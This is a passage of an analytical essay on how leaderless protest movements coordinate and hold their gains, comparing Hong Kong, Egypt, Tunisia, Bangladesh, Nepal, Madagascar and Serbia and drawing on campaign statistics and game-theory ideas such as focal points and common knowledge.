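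Both studies can be right about leadership, although they seem to disagree. An administrator could have great influence over a group that lost its prominence a month later. Urman and colleagues could not see who ran each channel, so they could not rule out that the same few people ran several of them. Albrecht and colleagues heard that one administrator often did run several groups through different accounts. Urman and colleagues also could not see private groups, where small teams made their own plans. There is good evidence that the movement had no lasting public headquarters on Telegram, but much weaker evidence on whether some individuals kept their influence throughout.

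### What is left of tactical freeze

Over the summer, the protests spread from the centre of the city to its residential districts. Protesters shut down much of the airport, formed human chains along the metro lines, sang in shopping malls and went on strike. *From the square to the shopping mall*, which mapped protest events and analysed Telegram channels, found that protests shifted from central civic spaces to everyday ones such as malls, offices and industrial buildings. It attributes this shift to new technology, surveillance and lessons from earlier failures.

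Most participants used several tactics. The city's police complaints watchdog commissioned the Centre for Communication and Public Opinion Survey's *Research Report on Public Opinion during the Anti-Extradition Bill (Fugitive Offenders Bill)* (2020), which reports 26 surveys of 17,233 people in total at protests between June and December. Of those surveyed at a protest on 14 October, 90 per cent said they had boycotted pro-government shops, 86 per cent had sung the protest anthem in public and 64 per cent had joined a human chain. Only 13 per cent said they had stood on the front line to impede the police.

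So a networked movement without recognised leaders can change tactics repeatedly for months. The protests had routines too, with clashes nearly every weekend, but the protesters were far less attached to them than the Egyptian activists were to a single square.

Tufekci's explanation of why movements freeze holds up better than the prediction. She stresses that members need practice in working together, and many Hong Kong protesters had some. Lee and colleagues found that 83.4 per cent of the 12,231 people in 19 of the protest-site surveys had protested before, and 60.6 per cent had taken part in the Umbrella Movement. Established organisations were also still active. The Civil Human Rights Front, a coalition of pro-democracy groups, organised some of the largest marches, including the one on 9 June that drew about a million people.

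A better version of the claim is that people in a leaderless movement can easily make any change that a small group can try by itself, because the others can copy it, ignore it or do something else. Changes that work only if nearly everyone goes along with them, such as dropping a demand, declaring a truce or stopping, should be much harder.

### Adding demands and dropping them

At first the protesters mainly wanted the government to withdraw the bill. By early July they had five demands: full withdrawal, an end to the official description of the 12 June protest as a riot, an amnesty for arrested protesters, an independent inquiry into the police, and democratic elections for the legislature and the chief executive. The Hong Kong government could withdraw the bill by itself, but it could not grant the last demand because the Chinese government sets the rules on democratic reform there. The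 movement had no allies in the national leadership.

The movement's aims therefore did change. In surveys between mid-July and mid-August, at least three-quarters of protesters agreed with shifting the focus from the bill to police brutality, and about 60 to 74 per cent agreed with shifting it to political reform. A new aim spreads the same way as a new tactic, because anyone can put it on a banner, but nobody could make all the other protesters drop an old one.

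This made the protests harder to coordinate. Early on, people spoke of brothers climbing the same mountain, each in their own way. In a discussion published by Digital Asia Hub about three months into the protests, the journalist Yuen-Ying Chan said that protesters found this easy when the bill was the only mountain, and harder once the demands multiplied. On 5 August, protesters held a general strike, blocked trains and staged seven rallies, and news of the clashes overshadowed the strike. Some LIHKG users had begun to hold press conferences to explain the cause, but they had no more authority to accept an offer than anyone else.

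The movement faced a test on 4 September, when Carrie Lam, Hong Kong's chief executive, announced that the government would withdraw the bill but refused the other demands. Nobody had the authority to decide for the movement whether to continue, but the protests went on. That decision emerged from what thousands of people did in the following days.

It was also what most of them wanted. In the protest-site surveys after the bill's suspension in June, nearly everyone wanted to continue, either at the same level or by escalating. People who wanted to stop had presumably stayed at home, so surveys of protesters overstate the agreement. But most of the wider public felt the same way. Just after the September announcement, a telephone survey found that 75.7 per cent thought the withdrawal insufficient. In another, of 2,008 residents in November and December, 70.0 per cent said the protesters should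 keep pressing for the other demands and 24.4 per cent said they should not. A leader who accepted the withdrawal as a settlement would have struggled to persuade people to go home.

Fear of reprisals gave protesters another reason to carry on. Between 72 and 92 per cent of those surveyed at protests thought it very possible that the government would take large-scale political revenge if the movement made no further gains. They had seen what happened to the leaders of the 2014 protests, so stopping was not obviously safer than continuing.

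However, the surveys included questions about whether the protests should continue, but apparently none about whether people would have settled for, say, an independent inquiry and an amnesty, with elections left for later. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Survey Findings on Views on Social Conflict in Hong Kong* (2019) reported that, of 716 residents interviewed in late August, 48.7 per cent thought both sides should make concessions. Many people may have supported the protests and also wanted a compromise. No representative could develop such a compromise and put it to the protesters, so nobody found out how many would have accepted it.

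### The rule against criticising militants

The rule that protesters should not split or publicly disown one another was perhaps the movement's most important strategic choice. Disputes over non-violence had divided moderates and militants in 2014, but in 2019 they agreed to treat their tactical differences as secondary and the government as the main opponent. According to an essay in Index on Censorship, militants joined a huge peaceful march the weekend after the airport protest, even though they thought such marches were useless.

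The rule made up for some of what the movement lacked, because groups did not have to agree on tactics as long as each left the others alone. About nine in ten of the protesters surveyed identified with the militants or felt represented by them. In mid-June about 70 per cent found radical tactics understandable when the government would not listen, and from late July more than 90 per cent did. Protesters had some reason to think force worked. The government kept pursuing the bill after a million people marched peacefully on 9 June, but suspended it three days after the blockade and clashes of 12 June.

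The drawback was that nobody could restrain a group that was doing harm. As protesters grew used to militant tactics, the share who thought that radical protests could alienate the public fell from between 50 and 60 per cent to about 30. In the telephone survey of November and December, a third of residents said that their view of the movement had worsened after protesters used violence, and only 11 per cent said it had improved. Residents especially disliked attacks on people with opposing views, but 62 per cent still supported the movement.

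*Solidarity and Implications of a Leaderless Movement in Hong Kong* uses several case studies and finds similar strengths and weaknesses in this arrangement. The movement's scattered decision-making platforms let peaceful and militant protesters divide the work. But the movement lacked legitimate negotiators who could calm a conflict, and violence damaged its legitimacy. Participants were anonymous and differed in their goals and in how much danger they would accept. They also tended to underestimate the risks of a tactic because they had not talked it through.

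Infiltrators could exploit the same openness. By mid-August, protesters believed police disguised as protesters were trying to steer them. In the Digital Asia Hub discussion, the media activist Oiwan Lam thought a ban on arguments among "brothers" no longer worked once some of them might be police.

### The campuses and the ballot box

In November the movement defended a fixed place, which it had set out to avoid. Fighting broke out at the Chinese University of Hong Kong on 11 November, and the standoff lasted five days. The police reported firing 1,576 rounds of tear gas and 1,312 rubber bullets on 12 November alone. In *To Lead or Not to Lead* (2020), the historian Rowena He, who taught at the university, describes students who felt that leaving would let down the people bringing them food and, above all, those fighting on the front line.

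Rowena He argues that "no central stage" had turned into an invisible form of power. It discouraged people with experience and skill from stepping forward, because they might seem to be claiming leadership. The more radical voices, which did not necessarily represent most protesters, became the central stage in practice and made uncompromising decisions. The argument rests on first-hand observation and on conversations with students, many of whom were still coming to terms with the standoff. It resembles Freeman's view of informal elites, but these voices gained influence by refusing to compromise, while Freeman's elites gained it through friendship.

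Less than two weeks later, the movement's supporters turned to a completely different tactic, voting. On 24 November, pro-democracy candidates won 388 of the 479 seats on Hong Kong's district councils. People who had been boycotting shops and building barricades also voted, whereas the young Egyptians Tufekci met had dismissed elections as pointless. The election provided a date, a list of candidates, one vote per person and a count everybody could see, none of which the forums could supply. Established parties and local candidates did much of the campaign work.

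The result gave the movement several hundred councillors with a narrow public mandate. District councils mainly advised on local matters, and their members had only a small part in choosing the chief executive and the legislature. The new councillors could have claimed to speak for the protesters, but the voters had not elected them to negotiate, and many protesters might have rejected them as another central stage.

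### Where a different choice was open

The government had one of the best chances to end the crisis early. On 15 June Lam suspended the bill but would not withdraw it, and the next day about two million people marched, mainly to demand full withdrawal. Many of them might have stopped protesting if she had withdrawn it that week, before protesters stormed the legislature on 1 July and police conduct became the main grievance. By September, withdrawal satisfied only a minority.

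After the withdrawal, the protesters could have declared victory and saved their strength for the November elections. The Civil Human Rights Front could have called off its own marches, and popular administrators could have urged their readers to rest, but neither could have stopped other protesters from continuing. An administrator who told people to go home would probably have lost readers to another channel, since the leading channels changed often. A truce would have required several organisations, channels and front-line groups to call for it together, and the militants to observe it. Leaving the campuses would have been simpler, because each group could have gone without anyone else's consent, in line with the slogan "be water".

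It is much less certain that any of this would have changed Beijing's response. On 30 June 2020 China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong that allows life sentences for secession and subversion. Pro-democracy groups disbanded and some well-known activists fled. Urman and colleagues found that the average number of new links per day among the Telegram channels fell by about 38 per cent, from 14,990 in the four months before the law to 9,229 in the three months after it. Some of that activity may have moved to private groups, and the pandemic had already stopped large protests early in the year. But the law still hurt the movement, even though it had no central leader, because it threatened ordinary members as well as organisers.

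The months of unrest gave Beijing a reason to act, and a movement that had stopped in September might have faced a later or milder law. But the pressure had been building for years. Hong Kong's government had tried to pass a national security law in 2003 and postponed it after half a million people marched. Between 2016 and 2018 the authorities disqualified six elected legislators and banned a party that favoured independence. Restraint in the autumn of 2019 might have gained time and kept some people out of prison, but it is hard to see how it would have persuaded Beijing to give up its control over elections.

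There is also little sign that leaders would have won more. A march led by a coalition helped stop a bill in 2003, and a movement without central leadership stopped another in 2019. Protesters failed to win democratic elections both in 2014, when they had recognised leaders, and in 2019, when they did not. Three episodes in one city cannot settle the matter, but in these cases the result depended more on what the protesters asked for than on whether they had leaders.

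## Holding gains after a government falls

Protesters removed their rulers in Tunisia and Egypt in 2011, and in Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar since 2024, which Hong Kong's protesters never did. They then had to keep what they had won.

People who agree only that a president must go can force that president out, mostly by refusing to cooperate. They stop work, block roads and ignore curfews until the officials and soldiers who keep the president in office decide that doing so is no longer worthwhile. But somebody then has to run the ministries, command the police and call an election. A movement that wants a say in this needs candidates all its supporters will vote for, a programme for them to carry out, and enough capable people to staff an administration. It also needs allies in the courts, the unions and the civil service who can resist if the new rulers start breaking the rules.

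A movement can gather a crowd in days, but most of these things take years to build. When a government falls suddenly, groups that already have them have a great advantage, even if they did little to bring it down.

### Egypt, 2011 to 2013

President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February 2011, after 18 days of protest, and a council of generals took over. Two Egyptian organisations were ready for what followed. The army had a chain of command, weapons and large business interests. The Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement founded in 1928, had branches and charities across the country and members used to following instructions, although successive governments had banned it. The crowds in Tahrir Square had no comparable organisation.

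The Brotherhood wanted early elections. Many of the young activists wanted a new constitution first, which would also have given them time to organise. In March 2011, about 77 per cent of voters approved constitutional amendments that set the faster timetable. In the parliamentary elections that winter, the Brotherhood's alliance won almost half the seats in the lower house, and a bloc of stricter Islamists won about a quarter. An alliance that included many of the young protesters won fewer than ten of the roughly 500 seats.

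In the first round of the presidential election, in May 2012, Mohamed Morsi of the Brotherhood won about 25 per cent of the vote and Ahmed Shafik, Mubarak's last prime minister, won about 24, which sent them to a run-off. Hamdeen Sabbahi and Abdel Moneim Aboul Fotouh, the two candidates whom many of the Tahrir protesters preferred, won about 38 per cent between them. Neither had withdrawn in favour of the other, and the movement had no body that could choose between them. Their voters might not all have followed such a choice, since some of Aboul Fotouh's were conservative Islamists who had little in common with Sabbahi's secular left. In the run-off, which Morsi narrowly won, many people who had risked their lives to remove Mubarak had to choose between his prime minister and the Brotherhood.

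In November 2012 Morsi issued a decree that barred the courts from overturning his decisions, and large protests followed. The next spring a new campaign, Tamarod ("rebellion"), collected signatures for his removal, 22 million by its own count. Huge crowds protested on 30 June 2013, and on 3 July the army deposed him. Many veterans of Tahrir welcomed his removal. The following month, security forces killed more than 800 of Morsi's supporters in one day, and before the end of the year courts were jailing secular activists too. The general who led the coup, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, became president in 2014.

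The article republished by PRIO uses Egypt to warn that a leaderless movement risks letting smaller, more disciplined groups outmanoeuvre a more inclusive majority. This describes the protesters' defeat well, but it is less helpful in explaining the fall of the Muslim Brotherhood, which had leaders, a programme and a large membership, won the parliamentary and presidential elections, and still lost power after a year. Organisation explains how the Brotherhood beat the protesters to office, but the army kept power because it also had weapons and, for a time, the support of much of the public. If the protesters had built a party in 2011, it might have lost power the same way.

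### Tunisia's settlement and how it ended

Tunisia's president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, had fled in January 2011. An Islamist party, Ennahda, won the first free election there too. By the summer of 2013 the country seemed close to breaking down. Gunmen had murdered two left-wing politicians, Chokri Belaid in February and Mohamed Brahmi in July. Dozens of opposition members walked out of the assembly that was writing a constitution, and crowds camped outside to demand that the government resign.

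But Tunisia had the UGTT, a trade union federation with several hundred thousand members and branches in every region, which had helped to spread the uprising against Ben Ali. The federation was not running for office, and neither Ennahda's government nor the opposition could ignore it, because it could stop much of the economy with a general strike. Together with the employers' federation, the human rights league and the bar association, it drew up a plan. Ennahda would hand over to a government without party politicians, and in return the opposition would go back to the assembly and help finish the constitution instead of forcing the assembly to dissolve. The parties signed the plan in October 2013. In January 2014 the assembly adopted the constitution by an overwhelming majority and the Ennahda government stepped down. Elections followed that autumn, and the four organisations received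 the Nobel Peace Prize in 2015.

Each camp feared that the other would get what it wanted from the bargain and then stop cooperating. The plan got around this commitment problem by tying the steps together, and the union could call a strike against whoever broke the agreement, a guarantee that the crowds in Tahrir Square could not have offered.

The union was also lucky. Tunisia's army was small and had seldom meddled in politics. Ennahda held only about two-fifths of the seats in the assembly, so it needed partners, and it had just seen Egyptian soldiers depose and kill members of the Muslim Brotherhood, a movement with a similar ideology. Strong unions and lawyers' associations might have achieved much less against Egypt's generals.

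On 25 July 2021 President Kais Saied, a law lecturer elected by a landslide two years earlier, dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament. Soldiers barred the parliament's doors. Many Tunisians celebrated because they were tired of a weak economy, a badly handled pandemic and quarrelling parties. The UGTT responded cautiously at first and did not call a general strike against him. In 2022 he put a new constitution to a referendum in which about 30 per cent of voters took part. The authorities later jailed many of his opponents, including Ennahda's leader. In 2024 he won re-election with about 90 per cent of the vote, after most of his serious rivals had been jailed or kept off the ballot.

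The union and its partners still existed in 2021. In 2013 they had mediated between two camps that both needed a deal, but Saied did not need one, and many of the organisations' members did not want to defend the parliament. Egypt went from the fall of its ruler to a coup in about two and a half years, and Tunisia took about ten and a half. Organisation seems to explain some of the extra time, but it did not prevent the reversal.

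### Bangladesh: the protesters found a party

Waging Nonviolence's *How Gen Z movements around the globe shared tactics and challenges* (2026) counts leaderless uprisings in 11 countries in 2025. In 2024, students in Bangladesh began protesting against quotas for government jobs. Government forces killed hundreds of people in July, which brought far more people onto the streets, and in August Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled to India.

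The students had recognised coordinators by then, and they wanted the economist Muhammad Yunus to head an interim government. He led one for a year and a half, although the constitution made no provision for it. Bhuiyan recounts in *Bangladesh's 2026 national election and referendum* that Yunus's government set up six reform commissions and then a "consensus commission" that negotiated with 33 parties. Twenty-four of them signed the resulting July National Charter. The National Citizen Party, or NCP, which protest leaders founded, also signed it. The charter's 84 proposals include a two-term limit for prime ministers, an upper house of parliament and independent courts.

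The movement had acquired leaders, a programme and a party by the time Bangladesh voted on 12 February 2026. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), one of the two parties that had dominated politics for decades, won 209 of the 297 seats declared, according to DW's *Bangladesh elections* (2026). Jamaat-e-Islami, an Islamist party, won 68, and the movement's party, the NCP, won six. The authorities had banned Hasina's party from the election, which mostly helped the BNP, which already had branches and known candidates throughout the country.

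The NCP had joined an alliance led by Jamaat, which had opposed independence in 1971 and collaborated with Pakistani forces. A new party with little money can gain a lot from an established partner, but an IANS report on the coalition (2026) describes heavy political damage to the NCP. In November 2026 Samanta Sharmin, one of the party's joint conveners, resigned. In a statement carried by the newspaper Manab Zamin (2026), she recalled warning about a year earlier that the party would suffer badly for the alliance. The six seats are therefore only a rough measure of the students' popularity, because the choice of partner put off some supporters and parties in an alliance have to divide constituencies among themselves.

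Voters approved the charter in a referendum on the same day, with 60.2 per cent in favour according to DW and nearly 68 per cent according to another report. According to the ballot question, the charter would bind whichever parties won the election. But the BNP had signed it with reservations. The charter proposed proportional representation for the upper house, which would make it harder for one party to control both houses, while the BNP wanted the make-up of the upper house to depend on the parties' seats in parliament. The BNP's manifesto also left out the charter's proposal that a prime minister should not lead a party at the same time. After the election, BNP members declined to be sworn in to the council that was to carry out the reforms, according to a Diplomat article summarised in IANS's *Bangladesh* (2026).

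Signatures and a popular vote could not bind a party with over two-thirds of the seats. Someone had to be able to punish a breach, as the UGTT could in Tunisia, but the NCP had only six votes in parliament. On 30 October 2026 it returned to its most familiar threat, warning of a blockade as it called for two ministers to resign (bdnews24.com, *NCP calls for resignations of home, power ministers; warns PM of blockade*, 2026).

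The charter may still have some effect. In early December a parliamentary committee aimed to recommend constitutional changes before the end of the month, according to bdnews24.com's *Parliamentary committee targets December for recommendations on constitutional changes* (2026). Critics quoted by DW in *Is Bangladesh backtracking on post-Hasina reforms?* (Times of Oman, 2026) think the momentum for reform is fading. Bangladeshis got a competitive election and a change of government, which they had not had under Hasina, but the BNP will decide how many of the other reforms they get.

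### Nepal: a poll on Discord and a ready-made party

On 8 September 2025, young Nepalis marched against corruption and a ban on social media. Security forces shot 19 of them dead. The next day crowds burned down parliament and politicians' homes, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. IANS's *Gen-Z revolution changes Nepal's politics, but economy struggles to keep pace* (2026) gives a final death toll of 77.

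Protesters then debated the succession on Discord, a chat service popular with video-game players. A poll they held there favoured Sushila Karki, a former chief justice known for her stand against corruption. Protest representatives also talked with the army and the president, who appointed her within days. Chenoweth and Cebul (2026), in *Why Gen-Z Is Rising*, write that activists on Discord chose the interim government. That is fair, but the president and the army also had to accept the choice.

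A crowd of strangers could settle this question because it was unusually simple. They had to pick one person to serve until the election, and the leading candidate was someone the army and the president would accept. Nobody could check who was voting, but this mattered little once the other parties to the talks were satisfied. The method would have been much less useful for writing an electoral law.

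The Rastriya Swatantra Party (RSP) won close to two-thirds of the seats in the election of 5 March 2026. Its candidate for prime minister was Balendra Shah, a 35-year-old rapper and engineer who had been mayor of Kathmandu. Shah beat Oli heavily in Oli's own constituency. Of the 165 directly elected constituency members, 140 were new, according to the Nepali news site Onlinekhabar (2026), and most of the established party leaders who stood lost their seats.

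The RSP had existed since 2022, before the protests, and already had members of parliament. Shah had become mayor that same year without any party's backing. Nepal's young voters could therefore join an organisation that was too new to be blamed for the old order but established enough to put up candidates across the country. In Bangladesh the only well-organised alternatives were parties with long histories of their own. This difference probably affected the two elections more than how the protesters had organised themselves.

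Shah took office on 27 March, and the next day the government detained Oli and the former home minister (Rana, *A generational change in Nepali politics*, 2026). The detentions responded to public anger over the shootings, but few people in parliament can stop a government with so large a majority from abusing such powers. The RSP is also having trouble governing itself. Its June convention took six days, many delegates left before it ended, and voting lists leaked from WhatsApp revealed factions, which the party officially opposes, according to The Kathmandu Post's *RSP elects new leadership in convention marred by delays, rifts* (2026). A year after the protests, IANS found that the economy had hardly changed, although politics had changed greatly.

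### Madagascar: the soldiers stay

In Madagascar, three city councillors in the capital called a protest against water and power cuts for 25 September 2025. Police arrested two of them in advance, which made people angrier, and young protesters inspired by Nepal clashed with the security forces daily. Repression kept the protesters from advancing for more than two weeks. Then soldiers from a unit called Capsat left their barracks to protect them, and they were able to take the capital's symbolic central square. President Andry Rajoelina fled, and four Capsat officers installed themselves at the head of the state, which the constitutional court approved. This account comes from Paingotra (2026), *Un an de Refondation*, which observes that so many groups took part that it is hard to credit any one of them with the victory. But the officers had made the decisive move, and they had a command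 structure that helped them take advantage of it.

Madagascar's military leader, Colonel Michaël Randrianirina, promised elections within two years, and none has been held yet, so protesters have had no chance to test their support in a vote. *Transition de la Refondation* (Mandimbisoa R., 2026) reports a timetable with a first vote in July 2027 and a presidential election before that December. A council of churches is to run a national consultation beforehand, starting in neighbourhoods and working up. In October 2026, its organisers were still training the people who would lead the meetings. That month Randrianirina ruled out any "political dialogue". *Transition à Madagascar* (Oeil d'Afrique, 2026) notes that no text binding on the government limits how long the transition may last.

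One of the youth groups has seats on the consultation committees. Its best-known activist, Mihary Rakotondravelo, said that "the basic demands still haven't been met", according to a Radio France Internationale article in allAfrica's *Madagascar* (2026). Protesters could try to force the officers out as they did Rajoelina, but the unit that protected the protesters last time now runs the country.

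### Serbia: two years to build a list

Serbia's students moved more slowly. In November 2024 the canopy of a railway station in Novi Sad collapsed and killed 16 people. Students blamed corruption, blockaded their universities and made decisions in open assemblies without naming leaders. Over nearly two years of protest, they came to demand an early election and back a list of candidates for it.

Serbia held the election on 25 October 2026. Projections gave the Student List 52 per cent of the vote and the coalition of Aleksandar Vucic, who had resigned as president to take part, 39.3 per cent. Vucic conceded and estimated that the students' list would have 135 to 140 of the 250 seats, according to Xinhua's *Serbia's Vucic concedes election defeat as student-led movement claims victory* (2026). RFE/RL's *Vucic Concedes Electoral Defeat, Setting Stage For New Era Of Serbian Politics* describes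 him as the country's dominant politician for more than a decade. A professor from Novi Sad formally headed the list, and another professor announced the victory. "I feel that we finally moved from protests to responsibility," said one student quoted in AsiaOne's *'Nobody heard us'* (2026).

The students' list has barely begun to govern, and Serbia must also hold a presidential election by the end of December. But the students got their supporters to vote for one set of candidates, which Egypt's protesters had not managed to do. It helped that Vucic's government did not collapse in the first weeks. In Egypt and Madagascar, the protesters won so quickly that they did not yet have a way to decide who would govern.

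### How often nonviolent campaigns succeed

Chenoweth and Cebul count 199 nonviolent campaigns between 1990 and 2020 that tried to remove a national leader or win independence, and report that 91 of them (46 per cent) succeeded. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) reports that the success rate fell from about 65 per cent in the 1990s to below 34 per cent after 2010. Campaigns also became smaller, with average peak participation falling from 2.7 per cent of the country's population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent since 2010.

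Protests began to succeed less often in the same years that leaderless protest became common, but something other than a lack of leaders must have made it harder for rebels of every kind to succeed. Armed groups usually have commanders, yet only about 8 per cent of violent revolts since 2010 have succeeded, also a smaller share than in earlier decades.

In the newer figures, campaigns also did better when more than half of those on the front line were under 30. Of these, 56 of 100 succeeded, compared with 35 of the other 99. But success did not rise steadily with youth participation, since campaigns with a limited amount succeeded 40 per cent of the time and those with a moderate amount only 32 per cent. Large youth participation was associated with more democracy in the following years, but not with lower youth unemployment, one of the things young people most often protest about.

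These rates mainly measure the first of the two tasks. A campaign to remove a ruler succeeds when the ruler goes, so the Egyptian uprising of 2011 counts as a success despite the coup two years later. A falling success rate is therefore weak evidence of whether leaderless movements are worse at keeping what they win.

### Whether a lack of leaders is the cause

Chenoweth and Cebul think it contributes. They mention the familiar trouble with containing violence and making credible promises. They also point out that negotiated transitions to democracy have often lasted longest, so groups with clear representatives are more likely to shape what follows. For this last claim they cite a manuscript by Sooyeon Kang that was still unpublished at the time, so the statistical evidence has had little outside scrutiny.

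Repression could produce the same pattern even if leaderlessness does no harm. A government that jails leaders and bans parties gives people a reason to organise without them, as Hong Kong's did after 2014, and it is also harder to defeat. Suppose 100 movements face harsh repression, 80 of them leaderless, and another 100 face mild repression, 20 of them leaderless. Suppose also that leaders make no difference to a movement's chance of winning, which is 20 per cent under harsh repression and 60 per cent under mild repression.

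| | Leaderless movements that win | Led movements that win |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh repression | 16 of 80 | 4 of 20 |
| Mild repression | 12 of 20 | 48 of 80 |
| All | 28 of 100 | 52 of 100 |

Led movements appear to do almost twice as well, even though leadership had no effect by assumption, so a researcher who compared only the totals would give movements bad advice.

In the real cases, protesters chose to be leaderless at least partly out of distrust, so repression does not seem to be the only cause. Al Majalla's *Gen Z is taking to the barricades* notes that none of the countries with Gen Z protests was an outright autocracy, with the possible exception of Bangladesh under Hasina. Most protesters had rejected alliances with opposition leaders because they saw those leaders as part of the system. Such distrust can develop even under a government that is not especially harsh.

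The timing of the failures also matters, because protesters in Egypt, Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar overcame repression and ran into trouble after their rulers had gone and could no longer arrest anybody. Repression may still have been indirectly responsible, since Mubarak's police had spent 30 years preventing secular parties from growing, which left few organisations that could compete with the Brotherhood in 2011. If so, organisation does matter, because repression did its damage by destroying it. Finding leaders would have gained the protesters nothing in the imaginary movements above, whereas an Egyptian movement that had somehow organised would have done better.

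Another possible explanation is that governments have learned to use the internet against protesters. Waging Nonviolence's *Lessons for nonviolent activism in an era of digital authoritarianism* argues that dictatorships were slow to understand the internet but have caught up. They can use chat histories, location data and lists of friends to identify dissidents and act before a protest starts. Soldiers are then less likely to change sides, because a government that has prevented a large protest does not have to order them to shoot at one. The article agrees that leaderless movements struggle to secure a transition after bringing down a dictator, so the two explanations can both be true, with surveillance accounting for failures to bring down a government and leaderlessness for failures afterward.

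Movements with leaders can also lose their gains. In Sudan, a recognised coalition of professional associations and parties helped to bring down Omar al-Bashir in 2019, appointed negotiators and signed a power-sharing agreement with the generals on the protesters' behalf. In October 2021 the generals, who had the army, broke the agreement and seized full power, and in 2023 two of them went to war with each other.

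Better evidence could separate these explanations. Researchers would need to measure repression before each movement began, then compare led and leaderless movements that faced about the same amount. If the difference disappeared, repression would be the better explanation. They would also need to track each kind's success rate over time. If governments have learned, led movements should be winning less often too, but if leaderlessness is the problem, the decline should be mainly among leaderless movements. Finally, they would need to record separately whether a movement removed the ruler and which gains it still held five or ten years later, since leaders may matter little for removing a ruler but a great deal for holding gains.

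Chance could help show whether keeping leaders matters, as it helped in Johnston's comparison of successful and failed attempts on insurgent leaders. Some protest leaders escape arrest because they happen to be away from home. If movements that kept their leaders through such luck negotiated better settlements than movements that lost theirs, the harshness of the government would be unlikely to explain the difference. Whoever classifies the movements should not know how they ended, because they might otherwise find leaders in every movement that won and call the defeated ones leaderless. Bangladesh would be hard to classify, since the protests had named coordinators but spread far beyond the people the coordinators could direct.

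### Bevins, Bayat and Nunes on what was missing

The American journalist Vincent Bevins interviewed more than 200 people for *If We Burn* (2023), a history of the mass protests of 2010 to 2020. In one of its main cases, a small Brazilian group that rejected hierarchy on principle organised marches against a bus fare rise in São Paulo in June 2013. After the police attacked the marchers, millions joined in, and the city cancelled the increase. But many of the newcomers had other grievances, and the founders neither could nor wanted to direct them. Right-wing groups learned from the protests and later led larger ones for the impeachment of President Dilma Rousseff, which Congress carried out in 2016.

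Bevins concludes that protests of this type are good at creating political openings but bad at using them. If a movement cannot speak for itself, journalists and politicians will decide what it meant, and whoever is already organised will take the power the government loses. He advises building organisations in advance, so that people can act together when the next opening comes. Egypt and Madagascar fit this account closely. Brazil fits it less well, because a deep recession and a vast corruption scandal followed the marches and might have led to Rousseff's impeachment anyway.

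The sociologist Asef Bayat argues that the protesters lacked ideas as much as organisation. *Revolution without Revolutionaries* (2017) compares the Arab uprisings with the revolutions of the 1970s, such as Iran's, whose leaders had spent years thinking about what should replace the existing state. The Arab protesters mobilised like revolutionaries but wanted the institutions of the old regime to reform themselves. Bayat calls the result a "refolution", a mixture of reform and revolution. It spares a country some of the violence of a full revolution, but it leaves the generals, judges and police chiefs in their posts. On this view, a spokesperson or a committee would not have saved the Tahrir Square uprising, because the protesters did not intend to take over the state.

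Bangladesh is a partial counterexample. Its July Charter was an unusually detailed plan for changing the state, and voters approved it, but its strongest supporters had too few seats to carry it out. Iran's revolution shows that a plan for power doesn't make the outcome free or democratic.

Rodrigo Nunes, a Brazilian philosopher, objects to the choice between having leaders and having none. In *Neither Vertical nor Horizontal* (2021), he treats leadership as something people do rather than a position they hold. Anyone who starts an action that others take up is leading for as long as those others follow. Like Freeman, he thinks every movement has some leadership, so the important questions are how much it has, what kind, and how widely its members share it. He also argues that no single organisation has to do everything, because parties, unions, assemblies and loose networks can form an "ecology"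 in which each supplies something the others lack.

This account is hard to prove wrong, since almost any defeat can be blamed on a poor mixture. But it describes the more successful cases better than a simple contrast between led and leaderless movements does. Tunisia's uprising spread without a commander, and a union federation later rescued the settlement. Nepal's protesters had no party, but voters could turn to one that already existed. In Serbia, student assemblies kept the protests going while professors stood for parliament. Each country had some people who could mount large protests and others who could hold office, and the second group either already existed or had time to form.

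## Acting together on a plan agreed beforehand

Serbia's students had nearly two years to work out how to decide together, and they could talk to one another throughout. Groups under heavier attack may lose contact just when they most need to coordinate. They can prepare by making some decisions early, while everyone can still talk. If the plan is good, they may later manage coherent action even if their leaders are dead and they cannot contact one another. Action is coherent when what separate groups do serves one aim and does not cancel out. The groups would then be survivable and have part of strategic capacity, because they could match means to an aim without anyone giving orders at the time.

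### Focal points

People can sometimes coordinate without agreeing on anything beforehand. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people to imagine having to meet someone in New York City on a certain day, with no place or time arranged and no way to communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. When they had to match an unseen partner by calling heads or tails, 36 called heads and six called tails. Grand Central, noon and heads are focal points, choices that people who cannot communicate expect each other to make. Each person can expect the other to think of noon, even though it is no better for a meeting than twenty to twelve.

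A focal point depends on shared background. Schelling surveyed people in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York arrive at Grand Central. Tourists might have split between several landmarks. Protesters often share this kind of background, which is why Egyptians knew to go back to Tahrir Square and Kenyans knew to march on the anniversary of the storming of parliament. The police can usually guess such places and dates too.

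Focal points work less well when people want different things. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich (2008) paid pairs of people to pick the same label, X or Y, without talking. When both players would earn the same either way, most picked X. When one label paid the first player ten cents more and the other label paid the second player ten cents more, on a prize of about five dollars, far fewer pairs matched. So a movement could probably rely on a focal point to choose the hour of a strike, but could hardly rely on one to settle the terms for ending it.

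### Common knowledge

A group may not act on a plan even if every member knows it. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the game theorist Michael Chwe imagines two colleagues at opposite ends of a crowded bus. A friend on the pavement shouts to them to get off and come for a drink. Each wants to go only if the other does. Both may hear the invitation but stay on the bus if neither can tell whether the other heard it. They lack common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on.

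Chwe uses this idea to explain why public ceremonies matter, since people at a ceremony can see each other receiving the message. The idea also explains why a company might pay extra to advertise a new kind of computer during the Super Bowl, if people will want the computer only when many others buy it. If a thousand workers each get a private letter calling a strike, they learn the same facts as they would from a speech to all of them, but each has to guess how many others got the letter and whether they believed it.

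It is hard for separated groups to create common knowledge. Suppose two generals must attack together and can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may catch. The first general proposes a time and waits for confirmation. The second confirms but cannot know whether the confirmation arrived, so the first must confirm the confirmation, and so on without end. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved in 1990 that no number of messages can produce common knowledge if any of them might be lost. In practice, each group needs only to be fairly confident that enough others will join. Still, it is much easier to settle the plan while everyone is in one room and leave only a short signal for later.

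### Ten groups and one day

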